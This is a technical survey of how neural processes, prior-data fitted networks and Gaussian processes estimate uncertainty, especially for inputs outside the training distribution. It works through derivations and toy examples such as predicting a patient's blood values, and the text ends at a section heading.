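# Neural processes and uncertainty outside the training distribution

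## Functions, queries and the kinds of uncertainty and shift

A neural process is a neural network that predicts the values of an unknown function from a handful of its points and puts error bars on each prediction. It learns to do this by training on many small data sets, each sampled from a different function. In *Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) placed the method between ordinary neural networks, which fit a single function to a large data set, and Gaussian processes, which define a distribution over functions. The error bars are the method's main attraction, and they matter most where there are few data to check them against.

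The online tutorial *The Neural Process Family* gives the example of a doctor who must predict a patient's response to treatment from the few measurements available since admission. Suppose the doctor has readings of one blood value from the first hours and wants to predict its level two days later. Many curves pass through the early readings, but they differ widely by the second day. Garnelo and colleagues showed the same effect with artificial curves. When their model had only one point, the curves they sampled from it differed widely away from that point. With 10 points and then 100, the samples came closer to the true curve.

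In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue that the source of uncertainty matters when a decision maker can refuse to decide, wait, or collect more data first, which is often possible. They concede that someone who has to act at once can often ignore the source. A system that defers hard cases to a human expert can refuse in this way. The expert cannot predict a coin toss better than the machine can, but may well recognize a case that is missing from the machine's data.

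Engineers usually judge a deferral rule by plotting coverage (the fraction of inputs on which the system still answers) against the error rate on those inputs. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that refusing inherently ambiguous inputs also lowers the error rate, so a good curve does not prove that the uncertainty score identifies inputs where the model lacks knowledge.

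Steiner's *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* approaches the subject from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Steiner imagines a model that rates situations by human values. Optimizing hard for a high rating can push a concept outside its "domain of validity", where the rating no longer means much, so a number that rises at the border of that domain would help. Steiner found the existing literature less relevant to alignment than expected, and blames this mostly on confused expectations, because uncertainty about human values turned out to differ from the kinds of uncertainty that the literature measures. Steiner also wants benchmarks based on decision problems, with specific criteria for good behavior outside the training data. Maximum uncertainty is not always the right response to a strange input. For example, a classifier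 of handwritten digits that receives the letter B should perhaps lean towards 8, or a squashed 13, and should certainly not treat 2 as equally likely.

### Tasks and distributions over functions

A *task* is one function to predict, together with the points sampled from it. The *context set* is the set of input–output pairs the model receives at prediction time. A *query* is an input whose output the model must predict (most papers call this a target). In the doctor's case, the patient's curve is the function, the early readings are the context set, and hour 48 is the query.

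An ordinary learning algorithm turns one data set into one predictor. *Meta-learning* trains a model to do that conversion. Each step of training a neural process picks a task, splits its points at random into context and queries, runs the network on the context, scores its predictions at the queries, and adjusts the weights to improve the score. The training functions come from the *task distribution*. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network takes a new patient's readings as context and makes a prediction in a single pass.

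A *stochastic process* is a distribution over functions, specified by the joint distribution of the function's values at every finite set of inputs. Garnelo and colleagues list the two conditions that make these joint distributions coherent. Reordering the inputs must leave the joint distribution unchanged (exchangeability), and averaging out some of the points must give the same distribution as never having included them (consistency).

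The *prior* is the distribution over functions before any context arrives. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, which favors the functions that fit the context set $\mathcal{D}$. The *posterior predictive distribution* at a query $x$ then averages over the functions that remain plausible:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, f)\, p(f \mid \mathcal{D})\, df$$

In a toy version of the hospital case, the blood value is recorded as its change since admission. It rises by one unit an hour in a third of patients, stays level in a third and falls by one unit an hour in a third, and every reading has noise with variance 1. The three candidate functions predict 10, 0 and −10 for hour 10. Without any informative reading, the predictive distribution at that hour has three separate humps and a variance of 67.7, of which 66.7 comes from the spread of the candidates and 1 from the noise. A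 reading of 5.2 at hour 5 practically rules out the level and falling functions, and the variance at hour 10 drops to just over 1.

A neural process does no such calculation at prediction time. Training pushes its output towards the posterior predictive distribution under the task distribution, so the task distribution acts as a learned prior.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

In the toy case the 66.7 is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which function is the right one. The remaining 1 is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the contrast with a coin toss and a question about Swahili: does "kichwa" mean head or tail? A person may give both answers even odds in either case, but a dictionary settles the second. The split of the variance follows from a standard identity (all terms are for a fixed query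 and context set):

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid f)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid f]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

For classification, researchers replace variance with entropy. The epistemic term then becomes the mutual information between the output and the unknown function, which is the amount by which learning the function would reduce uncertainty about the output.

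Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, without specifying which data. All three kinds of patient have the same value at admission, so a thousand readings at hour 0 leave the 66.7 unchanged. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general point with a smaller example. There are two possible inputs and one hidden bit. All the data come from the first input, where the labels are fair coin tosses independent of the bit. At the second input, the label equals the bit. The epistemic uncertainty at the second input stays at one bit however many samples come from the first, but a single sample from the second removes it. Young separates the epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from the part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The latter is likely to be large for queries far from all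 the data.

Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic uncertainty" means. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on language-model agents, consider a learner that has narrowed the probability of an event to either 0 or 1 but cannot tell which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models. Others define it as distance from the training data, which gives no fixed answer here. The disagreement definition seems the most useful for deciding when to defer, since this learner has no useful prediction for that input.

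Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and coworkers in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of many methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, and the aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones did. This result concerns the estimators and doesn't refute the concept of epistemic uncertainty, but it does mean that labeling an estimate "epistemic" proves little about how it behaves.

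### Out of distribution with respect to what

For an ordinary network, "out of distribution" means unlike the training data. For a neural process, it can mean unlike the context set of the present task or unlike the task distribution from which the training functions came. Hour 48 is far from the new patient's early readings. If the training patients had readings up to hour 72, the network was trained on gaps like this one, and training penalized error bars that were too narrow for them. If the training curves all stopped at hour 12, no training example constrained the output at hour 48. The query is equally far from the context in both cases, but there is a reason to trust the error bar only in the first.

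The second situation is *range shift*, where the test inputs lie in a region that training did not cover. For example, the training curves might all end at hour 12 while the query is for a much later time. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) studies the effect theoretically for transformers that learn from examples in their input. In its analysis, a change in the input distribution after training adds an error proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions (roughly, how far one must move the probability mass to turn one into the other). This error is separate from the posterior variance, so even an accurate estimate of an ideal Bayesian reasoner's uncertainty leaves it out.

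In *task shift*, the test function comes from a different distribution than the training functions, even though the inputs may all look familiar. For example, a patient's blood value may swing up and down over the day when the values of all the training patients drifted in straight lines. Suppose the value is back at its starting level at hour 5 and reaches 8 by hour 10. Under the toy prior, the hour-5 reading is strong evidence that the value is flat, so exact Bayesian updating predicts 0 at hour 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The update is computed correctly, but the prediction is off by eight standard deviations because the prior includes no patients whose values swing.

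In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) treat any real-world use of a prior-data fitted network as a task shift of some size. They distinguish tasks that the training prior can produce, though perhaps too rarely, from tasks to which it gives probability zero. Giving more weight to the right training tasks could help only with the first kind. Experimenters can also vary the size of the shift. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) tracks how several meta-learning methods perform on synthetic tasks as the shift grows.

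*Context–query shift* occurs within a single task when the queries follow a different input distribution than the context set. In a table of patient records, for example, the context rows might describe people in their thirties and the query rows people in their eighties. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which are transformers trained much like neural processes but on millions of synthetic data sets. In each of those data sets, the context and the queries come from the same process, so training never covers a mismatch between them, and accuracy can fall without any visible sign when one occurs. Predicting a late reading from early ones also involves this kind of shift, but training on forecasting tasks would include many examples of it.

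Nguyen and colleagues call a shift *harmful* if it degrades the predictions and *benign* if it does not. The eighty-year-olds may differ from the context rows in every column and still follow the same rule. An alarm that responds to any change in the inputs will go off for them even if the shift is benign.

Real cases often combine these shifts. Patients at a new hospital can be older, stay longer and have an unfamiliar disease, so it is hard to tell which shift made the predictions inaccurate.

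### Scoring predictions and warnings

The *log-likelihood* of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that it gave to the output that occurred. Higher is better. If a bell-shaped prediction is centered on 0 and the true value is 5, the log-likelihood is −13.4 with a standard deviation of 1 and −3.0 with a standard deviation of 5. If the true value is 0, the narrower prediction does better, with −0.9 against −2.5. The measure therefore favors error bars that are as narrow as possible while still reflecting the size of the actual errors. Many papers report it with the sign reversed, as negative log-likelihood or log loss.

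The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares two distributions instead of a prediction and an outcome:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $q$ matches $p$, and it is much larger for overconfidence than for excess caution. If the right standard deviation is 5 and the prediction uses 1, the divergence is 10.4, whereas the reverse mistake gives 1.1. Hülskamp and colleagues use the result that a predictor's average log loss exceeds that of the exact posterior predictive distribution by the expected KL divergence between them. Minimizing log loss over the training tasks therefore drives a network towards the posterior predictive distribution of the training prior. Under task shift, a different distribution is optimal, and training did not push the network towards it.

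*Expected calibration error* measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts classifications into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. If a model is right on 70 of the 100 answers given with 90% confidence, that bin has a gap of 0.2. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the result depends on the choice of bins. They also note that a calibrated model can be uninformative. For example, a model that always reports the base rate of a disease has no calibration error but cannot distinguish between patients. Good calibration on familiar data is also weak evidence of good calibration under shift.

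The two area measures assess how well an uncertainty score detects shifted inputs. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. *AUPR*, the area under the precision–recall curve, also depends on how rare the shifted inputs are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs have shifted, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the normal ones. These rates correspond to a respectable AUROC, but the detector raises 495 false alarms and only about 15% of its warnings are correct, a low precision that AUPR reflects.

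Both area measures depend only on the order of the scores. Error bars a hundred times too narrow everywhere would have the same AUROC as correct ones, so good detection does not show that the error bars are the right size. Some papers also use AUROC to grade a classifier's ordinary predictions, which is easy to confuse with its use for detection.

Methods differ in how they produce error bars for queries far from the data. A neural process learns its prior from a large collection of related functions and relies on the new function resembling them. With a Gaussian process, the modeler specifies the prior through explicit assumptions about how smooth or periodic the function is, so a formula determines the predictions far from the data. With a deep ensemble, the modeler trains several networks independently, without stating a distribution over functions, and treats disagreement among their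 predictions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

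## Learning the prior from many functions: neural processes

A hospital that wants to predict a new patient's blood values may already have thousands of curves from earlier patients. In *Conditional Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) argue that a model should learn its prior from such a collection. They compare this approach with two older ones. Practitioners can build little prior knowledge into an ordinary network's architecture and loss function, so it needs a lot of data on each new function. A Gaussian process can predict from few points, but a suitable prior is hard to design, and exact prediction takes much more computation as the data grow.

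Garnelo and colleagues' central argument is that a practitioner's formula for the prior is "ultimately intended to summarize their empirical experience", so if that experience exists as data, the practitioner can skip the formula and train on the data. This should help most when examples of a regularity are easy to collect but the regularity is hard to write down. In one experiment, each curve switched at a random point along the axis between two functions with different statistical properties. A Gaussian process needs extra modeling for such curves, whereas the researchers only had to change the neural process's training set.

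Neural processes gain this flexibility and predict in a single forward pass, but they lose the guarantee, which Gaussian processes offer, that predictions from different context sets all follow from a single prior.

### The conditional neural process

A conditional neural process (CNP) has two networks, an encoder $h$ and a decoder $g$. The encoder turns each of the $n$ context pairs into a vector, the model averages these vectors, and the decoder combines the average with the query $x$ to produce a mean and a variance:

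$$r_i = h(x_i, y_i), \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad (\mu, \sigma^2) = g(x, r)$$

The prediction is a normal distribution with this mean and variance. For the one-dimensional curves in the original experiments, the encoder had three layers and produced 128 numbers per pair, and the decoder had five layers. Because the model averages the encoder's outputs across the context pairs, their order makes no difference and their number can vary.

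The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true outputs at the queries:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \log \mathcal{N}\big(y_j;\ \mu(x_j, r),\ \sigma^2(x_j, r)\big)\right]$$

Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce this loss. (In practice, researchers often score the model on the context points as well.)

The network learns to predict the variance by maximizing the log-likelihood, without being given target variances. For a single output, the log-likelihood is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - (y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Averaged over many training cases with similar contexts and queries, this is highest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error in those cases. The network therefore learns to output the typical size of error in similar training cases. Because the number of context points varies during training, it also learns how the error shrinks with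 more points.

The best-known of the original experiments used CelebA, a data set of celebrity photographs. Each photograph was one function from pixel coordinates to color, and the context set was a sample of its pixels. With 10 random pixels as context, the CNP's mean squared error over the whole image was 0.039, compared with 0.247 for a Gaussian process and 0.215 for a nearest-neighbor method. A CNP trained on faces can use regularities such as their symmetry, which a Gaussian process with a standard kernel cannot express. This learned prior was less useful with 1,000 pixels, where the Gaussian process had an error of 0.001 and the CNP 0.009.

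These figures measure only the accuracy of the predicted means. To test the variances, Garnelo and colleagues had the model reconstruct handwritten digits, always choosing the pixel with the highest predicted variance as the next context pixel. This gave better reconstructions than choosing pixels at random, so the variances ranked the pixels usefully, but the test could not show whether they were the right size.

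### What the training objective recovers

Training shows the network individual outputs and never the posterior predictive distribution itself. A short derivation explains why the network should nevertheless approach that distribution. Write $q_\theta(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ for the network's prediction and $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ for the true distribution of the output among all training tasks that produce the context set $\mathcal{D}$ and the query $x$. The expected loss is

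$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D},x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ inside the expectation splits the loss into two terms:

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D},x}\Big[\underbrace{H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big)}_{\text{does not depend on } \theta} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{D})\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big)\Big]$$

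The entropy $H$ depends only on the tasks, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence. This divergence is never negative and equals zero when $q_\theta = p$, so the loss is lowest there.

In each training task, a function drawn from the task distribution generates both the context and the query's output, so $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ is the posterior predictive distribution with the task distribution as the prior. *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2020) proves this result for neural processes in general.

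The derivation assumes that the network can represent the exact distribution, but a CNP with a normal output distribution cannot always do so. In the toy hospital case without any informative reading, the exact distribution at hour 10 has three humps, at −10, 0 and 10. The best single normal distribution has the same mean, 0, and the same variance, 67.7. Its density at 5 is about 0.04, where the exact density is about one in a million.

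It also assumes unlimited training tasks and an optimizer that finds the global minimum. Real training satisfies neither assumption, so an amortization error remains.

For queries far from the data, the most important assumption is that training covered such cases. The loss averages only over context sets and queries that training can generate, so a network can minimize it whatever it outputs for others. Foong and colleagues assume in their proof that training includes context sets of every size and inputs from the whole input space. They add that practitioners usually restrict both, so one can expect reasonable predictions only within the ranges that training covered.

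### A straight-line example

Suppose every training function is a straight line through the origin, $y = ax + \varepsilon$, with a slope $a$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise $\varepsilon$ with variance 0.01. The context set is the single point (1, 1), and the query is $x = 10$. Bayes' rule gives the ideal network's output exactly.

The prior contributes a precision (one over the variance) of 1 to the estimate of the slope. The context point contributes $1/0.01 = 100$. The posterior for the slope is therefore normal, with

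$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{1 + 100} = 0.0099, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{100 \times 1}{101} = 0.990$$

At $x = 10$, the mean is $10 \times 0.990 = 9.90$. The variance is $10^2 \times 0.0099 + 0.01 = 1.00$, so the standard deviation is also 1.00. The mean is slightly below 10 because the prior pulls the slope towards 0. Almost all the variance comes from the unknown slope, but the network outputs only the total.

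At $x = 1$, next to the context point, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.14. The error bar grows with distance because an error in the slope shifts the prediction more further out. A network can learn this from its training errors. If it used the noise level, 0.1, as its standard deviation at $x = 10$, its average log-likelihood there would be −48.6, compared with −1.4 for the ideal output. Gradient descent would therefore quickly widen the error bar, provided that the training tasks include queries that far out.

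Trained networks can come close to this ideal. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) compares the predictions of a 10-layer transformer, trained on noisy linear functions, with the exact Bayesian predictions. The transformer approximated them in a variety of settings, but less well as the number of input dimensions grew and as the prior had more mixture components. The straight line, with one input dimension and one component, is about the easiest case.

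### The latent neural process

A CNP predicts each query separately, which is a problem when a decision depends on several outputs at once. In the straight-line example, the output at $x = 20$ must be twice the output at $x = 10$, apart from noise. Under the exact posterior, the difference $y(20) - 2y(10)$ has a standard deviation of 0.22. Even an ideal CNP treats the two outputs as independent, which implies a standard deviation of 2.8 for this difference. Sampling from it may give 11 at $x = 10$ and 18 at $x = 20$, although no line through the origin passes near both points.

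In *Neural Processes*, Garnelo and colleagues solved this problem with a random vector $z$ that all the queries of a task share. The average encoding $r$ now determines a normal distribution $q(z \mid \mathcal{D})$. The model samples $z$ once and decodes every query with it, so each sample of $z$ corresponds to one complete function. For straight lines, $z$ could simply be the slope. The predictive distribution for a set of queries averages over $z$:

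$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_m \mid x_1, \ldots, x_m, \mathcal{D}) = \int \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x_j, z)\; q(z \mid \mathcal{D})\, dz$$

Averaging over $z$ can also produce a predictive distribution with several peaks, even if the decoder outputs only normal distributions. *Sparse Gaussian Neural Processes* (2025) describes a version in which the decoder's noise variance is the same at every query, so any widening of the error bars away from the context must come from differences between the sampled functions.

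The integral has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. Garnelo and colleagues therefore trained the model on a variational objective, a substitute for the log-likelihood that is easier to compute. During training the outputs at the queries are available, so the encoder can also process the combined set $\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{T}$, where $\mathcal{T}$ contains the queries with their outputs. The objective, which training maximizes, is

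$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NP}} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{T})}\Big[\sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid x_j, z)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{T})\,\|\,q(z \mid \mathcal{D})\big)$$

The sum measures how well the decoder predicts the outputs when $z$ comes from the better-informed distribution. The KL term penalizes any difference between that distribution and the one based on the context alone, which is all the model will have at prediction time.

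The result about the posterior predictive distribution does not carry over directly. Foong and colleagues show that $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NP}}$ equals the log-likelihood minus a further KL divergence. This divergence compares $q(z \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{T})$ with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when $q(z \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the prior and the outputs at the queries are observed. Training can therefore raise the objective by shrinking this divergence, even if the predictions get somewhat worse. Foong and colleagues propose estimating the log-likelihood itself by sampling $z$ several times from $q(z \mid \mathcal{D})$, averaging the resulting likelihoods and taking the logarithm. They used between 16 and 32 samples in their experiments.

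Garnelo and colleagues tested whether the sampled functions could guide a search for the minimum of an unknown curve in as few evaluations as possible. They used Thompson sampling, which draws one function from the model, evaluates the true curve at that function's minimum, adds the result to the context and repeats. The neural process needed 0.26 times as many steps as random search. A Gaussian process with the correct kernel needed 0.14 times as many, which was the best achievable result because a Gaussian process had generated the curves. The neural process's samples were useful, but noisier than exact ones.

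A CNP can produce coherent samples without a latent variable if it predicts the queries one at a time. It samples an output at the first query, adds that point to the context set and moves on to the next query. If an ideal CNP for the straight lines samples 11 at $x = 10$, it then predicts 21.98 at $x = 20$ with a standard deviation of 0.22. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) describes this autoregressive mode as very accurate but computationally intensive, since every query takes a separate forward pass. The order of the queries can also affect the result, although it would not if the network matched the exact posterior.

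### Attention and transformers

The early models often fit their context points poorly. In *Attentive Neural Processes*, Kim, Mnih and colleagues (2019) observed inaccurate means and excessive variances at the context inputs. They suspected the averaging step, which gives every context point the same weight for every query. Larger vectors improved the fit, but only up to a limit.

Different context sets can also have the same average. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) gives an example with an encoder that returns each pair unchanged. The pairs (0, 1) and (2, 1) have the average (1, 1), and so do (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so the decoder receives the same input for both sets. A better encoder can give these two sets different averages, but Young proves that any encoder with a fixed output size will give some different sets the same average once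 there are enough context points.

Averaging can discard the size of the context set in the same way. Ten copies of the point (1, 1) have the same average encoding as one copy. In the straight-line example, ten such readings should reduce the standard deviation at $x = 10$ from 1.00 to 0.33, but a CNP with a plain average must give the same error bar in both cases. Summing the encodings instead would preserve the count.

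Kim and colleagues replaced the average with *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the query:

$$r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big(a(x) \cdot k_i\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(a(x) \cdot k_j\big)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the encoding of a context pair, and small networks compute the vectors $a(x)$ and $k_i$. The weight is large when these two vectors are similar, much as a Gaussian process's kernel determines which observations matter for a query. Kim and colleagues kept the latent variable alongside attention. The new model fitted the context points much more closely than the original and learned faster in wall-clock time, although each prediction took longer.

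Foong and colleagues later used this attentive model to compare the two training objectives. On functions from two kinds of Gaussian process, directly estimating the log-likelihood gradient gave better test scores than the variational objective (−0.73 against −0.96, and −1.14 against −1.37). The variational objective did better on sawtooth waves (0.20 against 0.09). They also found that the variational objective had made the model's latent variable deterministic, which in effect turned the model into a CNP.

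Attention between queries and context points still scores each context point without regard to the others. Young proves that this kind of attention cannot reproduce a Gaussian process's predictions in general, because the correct weight of each context point depends on where the other points are. For example, if a doctor takes two blood readings a minute apart, the second adds little, so a Gaussian process gives the pair less weight than it would give two readings from different hours. *Self-attention*, in which the context points also attend to one another, removes this obstacle.

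A network needs several layers of self-attention to imitate a Gaussian process accurately. Young shows that the required number of layers grows with the square root of the kernel matrix's condition number, a measure of how nearly redundant the observations are. For standard kernels, the condition number usually rises as the context set grows, so a transformer of fixed depth will eventually have too few layers. These theorems describe what a network can represent, and training may not find the right weights even when they exist.

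Nguyen and Grover (2022), in *Transformer Neural Processes*, built the whole model from self-attention. Each context pair is one token, and each query is a token with a zero in place of the unknown output. They removed the position labels that transformers normally add, so the order of the context pairs would not matter. The model has no latent variable, so they could train it on the exact log-likelihood. One version predicts each query's output independently, another predicts a joint normal distribution with a full covariance matrix, and a third predicts the outputs one after another.

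All the models were trained on smooth functions from a Gaussian process. On new functions of the same type, the average log-likelihood was 1.63 for the sequential transformer, 1.39 for the independent transformer, 0.81 for the attentive latent model and 0.26 for the CNP. On periodic functions, which were absent from training, the independent transformer scored −3.53 and the CNP −1.40, so a better fit to the training distribution did not guarantee a better result outside it.

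### Prior-data fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) by applying the same training procedure to synthetic tasks. This required only a program that samples functions from a prior, which can easily generate a practically unlimited supply of tasks. Because the exact prior is known, the researchers could also compare the network's predictions with the correct ones for simple priors.

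The PFN outputs a bar chart instead of a normal distribution. Each bar covers an interval of the output range, with the intervals chosen to be equally probable under the prior, and the network assigns a probability to each. With enough bars, this can approximate almost any continuous distribution, including the three-humped one in the hospital case.

When the prior was a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the network's means and error bars nearly matched the exact ones. The researchers then also made the smoothness and scale of the functions random, which rules out an exact formula. The PFN came closer to the true posterior predictive distribution than two standard approximations did. It was more than 200 times faster than a method that fits a single best value for these settings, and at least 1,000 times faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples in sequence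 from the posterior. These comparisons exclude training time. In both experiments, the test tasks came from the training prior.

*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from predictions to the parameters of a statistical model. In the slope example, such a network would return samples of $a$ itself. On real data sets, the paper's network produced samples similar in quality to those from MCMC and variational methods.

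With PFNs, someone has to write the sampling program, so the prior is again a matter of judgment, although a program can express assumptions that have no convenient formula. This weakens the original argument for neural processes, that nobody has to guess the prior. That argument applies fully only when the training functions are real, such as the CelebA photographs or the hospital's own records. Many neural process experiments, including most of those with one-dimensional curves, also use artificial functions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) classes PFNs among "post-Bayes" methods, which still aim to measure epistemic uncertainty but depart from conventional Bayesian inference.

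### Prediction cost and the state of the architectures

The table shows how the cost of a prediction grows with the number of context points $n$ and queries $m$.

| Model | How it uses the context | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| CNP | one average for all queries | $n + m$ |
| Latent neural process | one average, then a sample of $z$ | $n + m$ per sample |
| Attentive neural process | weighted average for each query | $n(n + m)$ |
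| Transformer neural process, independent version | self-attention, then attention from each query | $n(n + m)$ |
| Exact Gaussian process | inverse of a covariance matrix | $(n + m)^3$ |

With 1,000 context points and 100 queries, these expressions come to 1,100 for the CNP, 1.1 million for the attention models and 1.3 billion for the Gaussian process. They leave out constant factors, which are large for neural networks because each unit of work involves thousands of weights. For a patient with 20 readings, even the Gaussian process's cubic computation is trivial. The savings matter when context sets are large or a system must make predictions for a great many functions, and they have to outweigh the computation used in training, which a Gaussian process avoids.

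According to Mortimer and colleagues, transformers had become the most accurate general-purpose architecture for neural processes by 2026. Convolutional models, which build in translation equivariance, remain an alternative for data on regular grids. Young considers a plain CNP sufficient for small parametric families such as straight lines. Latent models also remain in use. *NPBoost* (2026), for example, combines one with a gradient-boosted model of the effects that all tasks share.

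Recent work on transformer neural processes has concentrated on reducing computation. When a new data point arrives, a standard transformer neural process has to recompute its representation of the entire context set. Mortimer and colleagues let each context point attend only to earlier ones, as language models do with words, so the stored results for old points stay valid. The computation needed for an update then grows in proportion to the size of the context set instead of its square. Accuracy on synthetic functions, tables and temperature data was about the same as before, or better.

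The change makes the model's predictions depend on the order of the context points, whereas an exact Bayesian calculation assigns a set of observations the same joint probability in any order. Mortimer and colleagues measured how far each model departs from this ideal when the data arrive one point at a time. The new model did about as well as the standard transformer, which also departs from it. The standard transformer ignores the order of a fixed context set, but its successive predictions need not be consistent with a single joint distribution.

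## Writing the prior down: Gaussian processes

A neural process needs a collection of related functions before it can predict anything. A hospital that measures a new substance in its first patient has no such collection, but a doctor may still know that the level changes smoothly over several hours. A modeler can express that knowledge in a Gaussian process (GP) by choosing a *mean function* $m(x)$, the expected output at each input before any data arrive, and a *kernel* $k(x, x')$, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. These two functions specify a joint normal distribution for the outputs at any finite set of inputs. The method is older than most of machine learning. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* notes that it is called kriging in geostatistics.

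A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the prior variance, and the *length scale* $\ell$ controls how quickly the function can change. With a length scale of six hours, readings six hours apart have a correlation of 0.61, readings 12 hours apart 0.14, and readings a day apart almost none. A doctor who believes that yesterday's level helps predict today's can object to this length scale before the model receives any readings.

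The Bayesian update is also exact if the observations have no noise or additive Gaussian noise, as another textbook chapter, *Gaussian Processes*, explains. A GP in this setting therefore has no amortization error. It also needs only one data set, because the kernel supplies what a neural process has to learn from other tasks.

### The posterior mean and variance

Write $X$ for the context inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ for their outputs, $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of context inputs, and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance. At a query $x$, the function's value has a normal posterior distribution with this mean and variance:

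$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k(x, X)\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,(\mathbf{y} - m(X))$$

$$v(x) = k(x, x) - k(x, X)\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k(X, x)$$

The vector $\mathbf{y} - m(X)$ contains the differences between the observed outputs and the prior mean. The vector $k(x, X)$ contains the covariances between the query and each context point, so with a squared-exponential kernel, nearby points get more weight. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of noisy points and of points that largely repeat one another. In the second formula, $k(x, x)$ is the prior variance at the query, and the term after the minus sign is how much the context set reduces it. The variance of a new noisy reading is $v(x) + \sigma^2$. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the standard textbook, has a full chapter on this kind of regression.

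The outputs $\mathbf{y}$ appear only in the formula for the mean. For a fixed kernel, the width of the error bars depends on where the observations are, not on their values. If a reading is ten standard deviations from its prediction, the error bars elsewhere are as narrow as if it had matched the prediction exactly.

### Return to the prior

Suppose the kernel has variance 1 and length scale 1, and the context set is one noise-free observation. At distance $d$ from it, the posterior variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. The posterior mean differs from the prior mean by $e^{-d^2/2}$ times the observation's difference from the prior mean.

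| Distance from the observation | Posterior variance | Fraction of the difference kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Two length scales from the observation, the prediction is close to what it would have been without any data. People who call GPs cautious usually mean this behavior.

However, the error bars can never be wider than the prior's, and the prior variance is also an assumption. Suppose that for the patient whose blood value rises by one unit an hour, the modeler chose a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 5 and a length scale of six hours. If the readings stop at hour 12, the GP's prediction for hour 48 is back at the prior mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The true value is 48, more than nine standard deviations away.

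### Fitting the kernel

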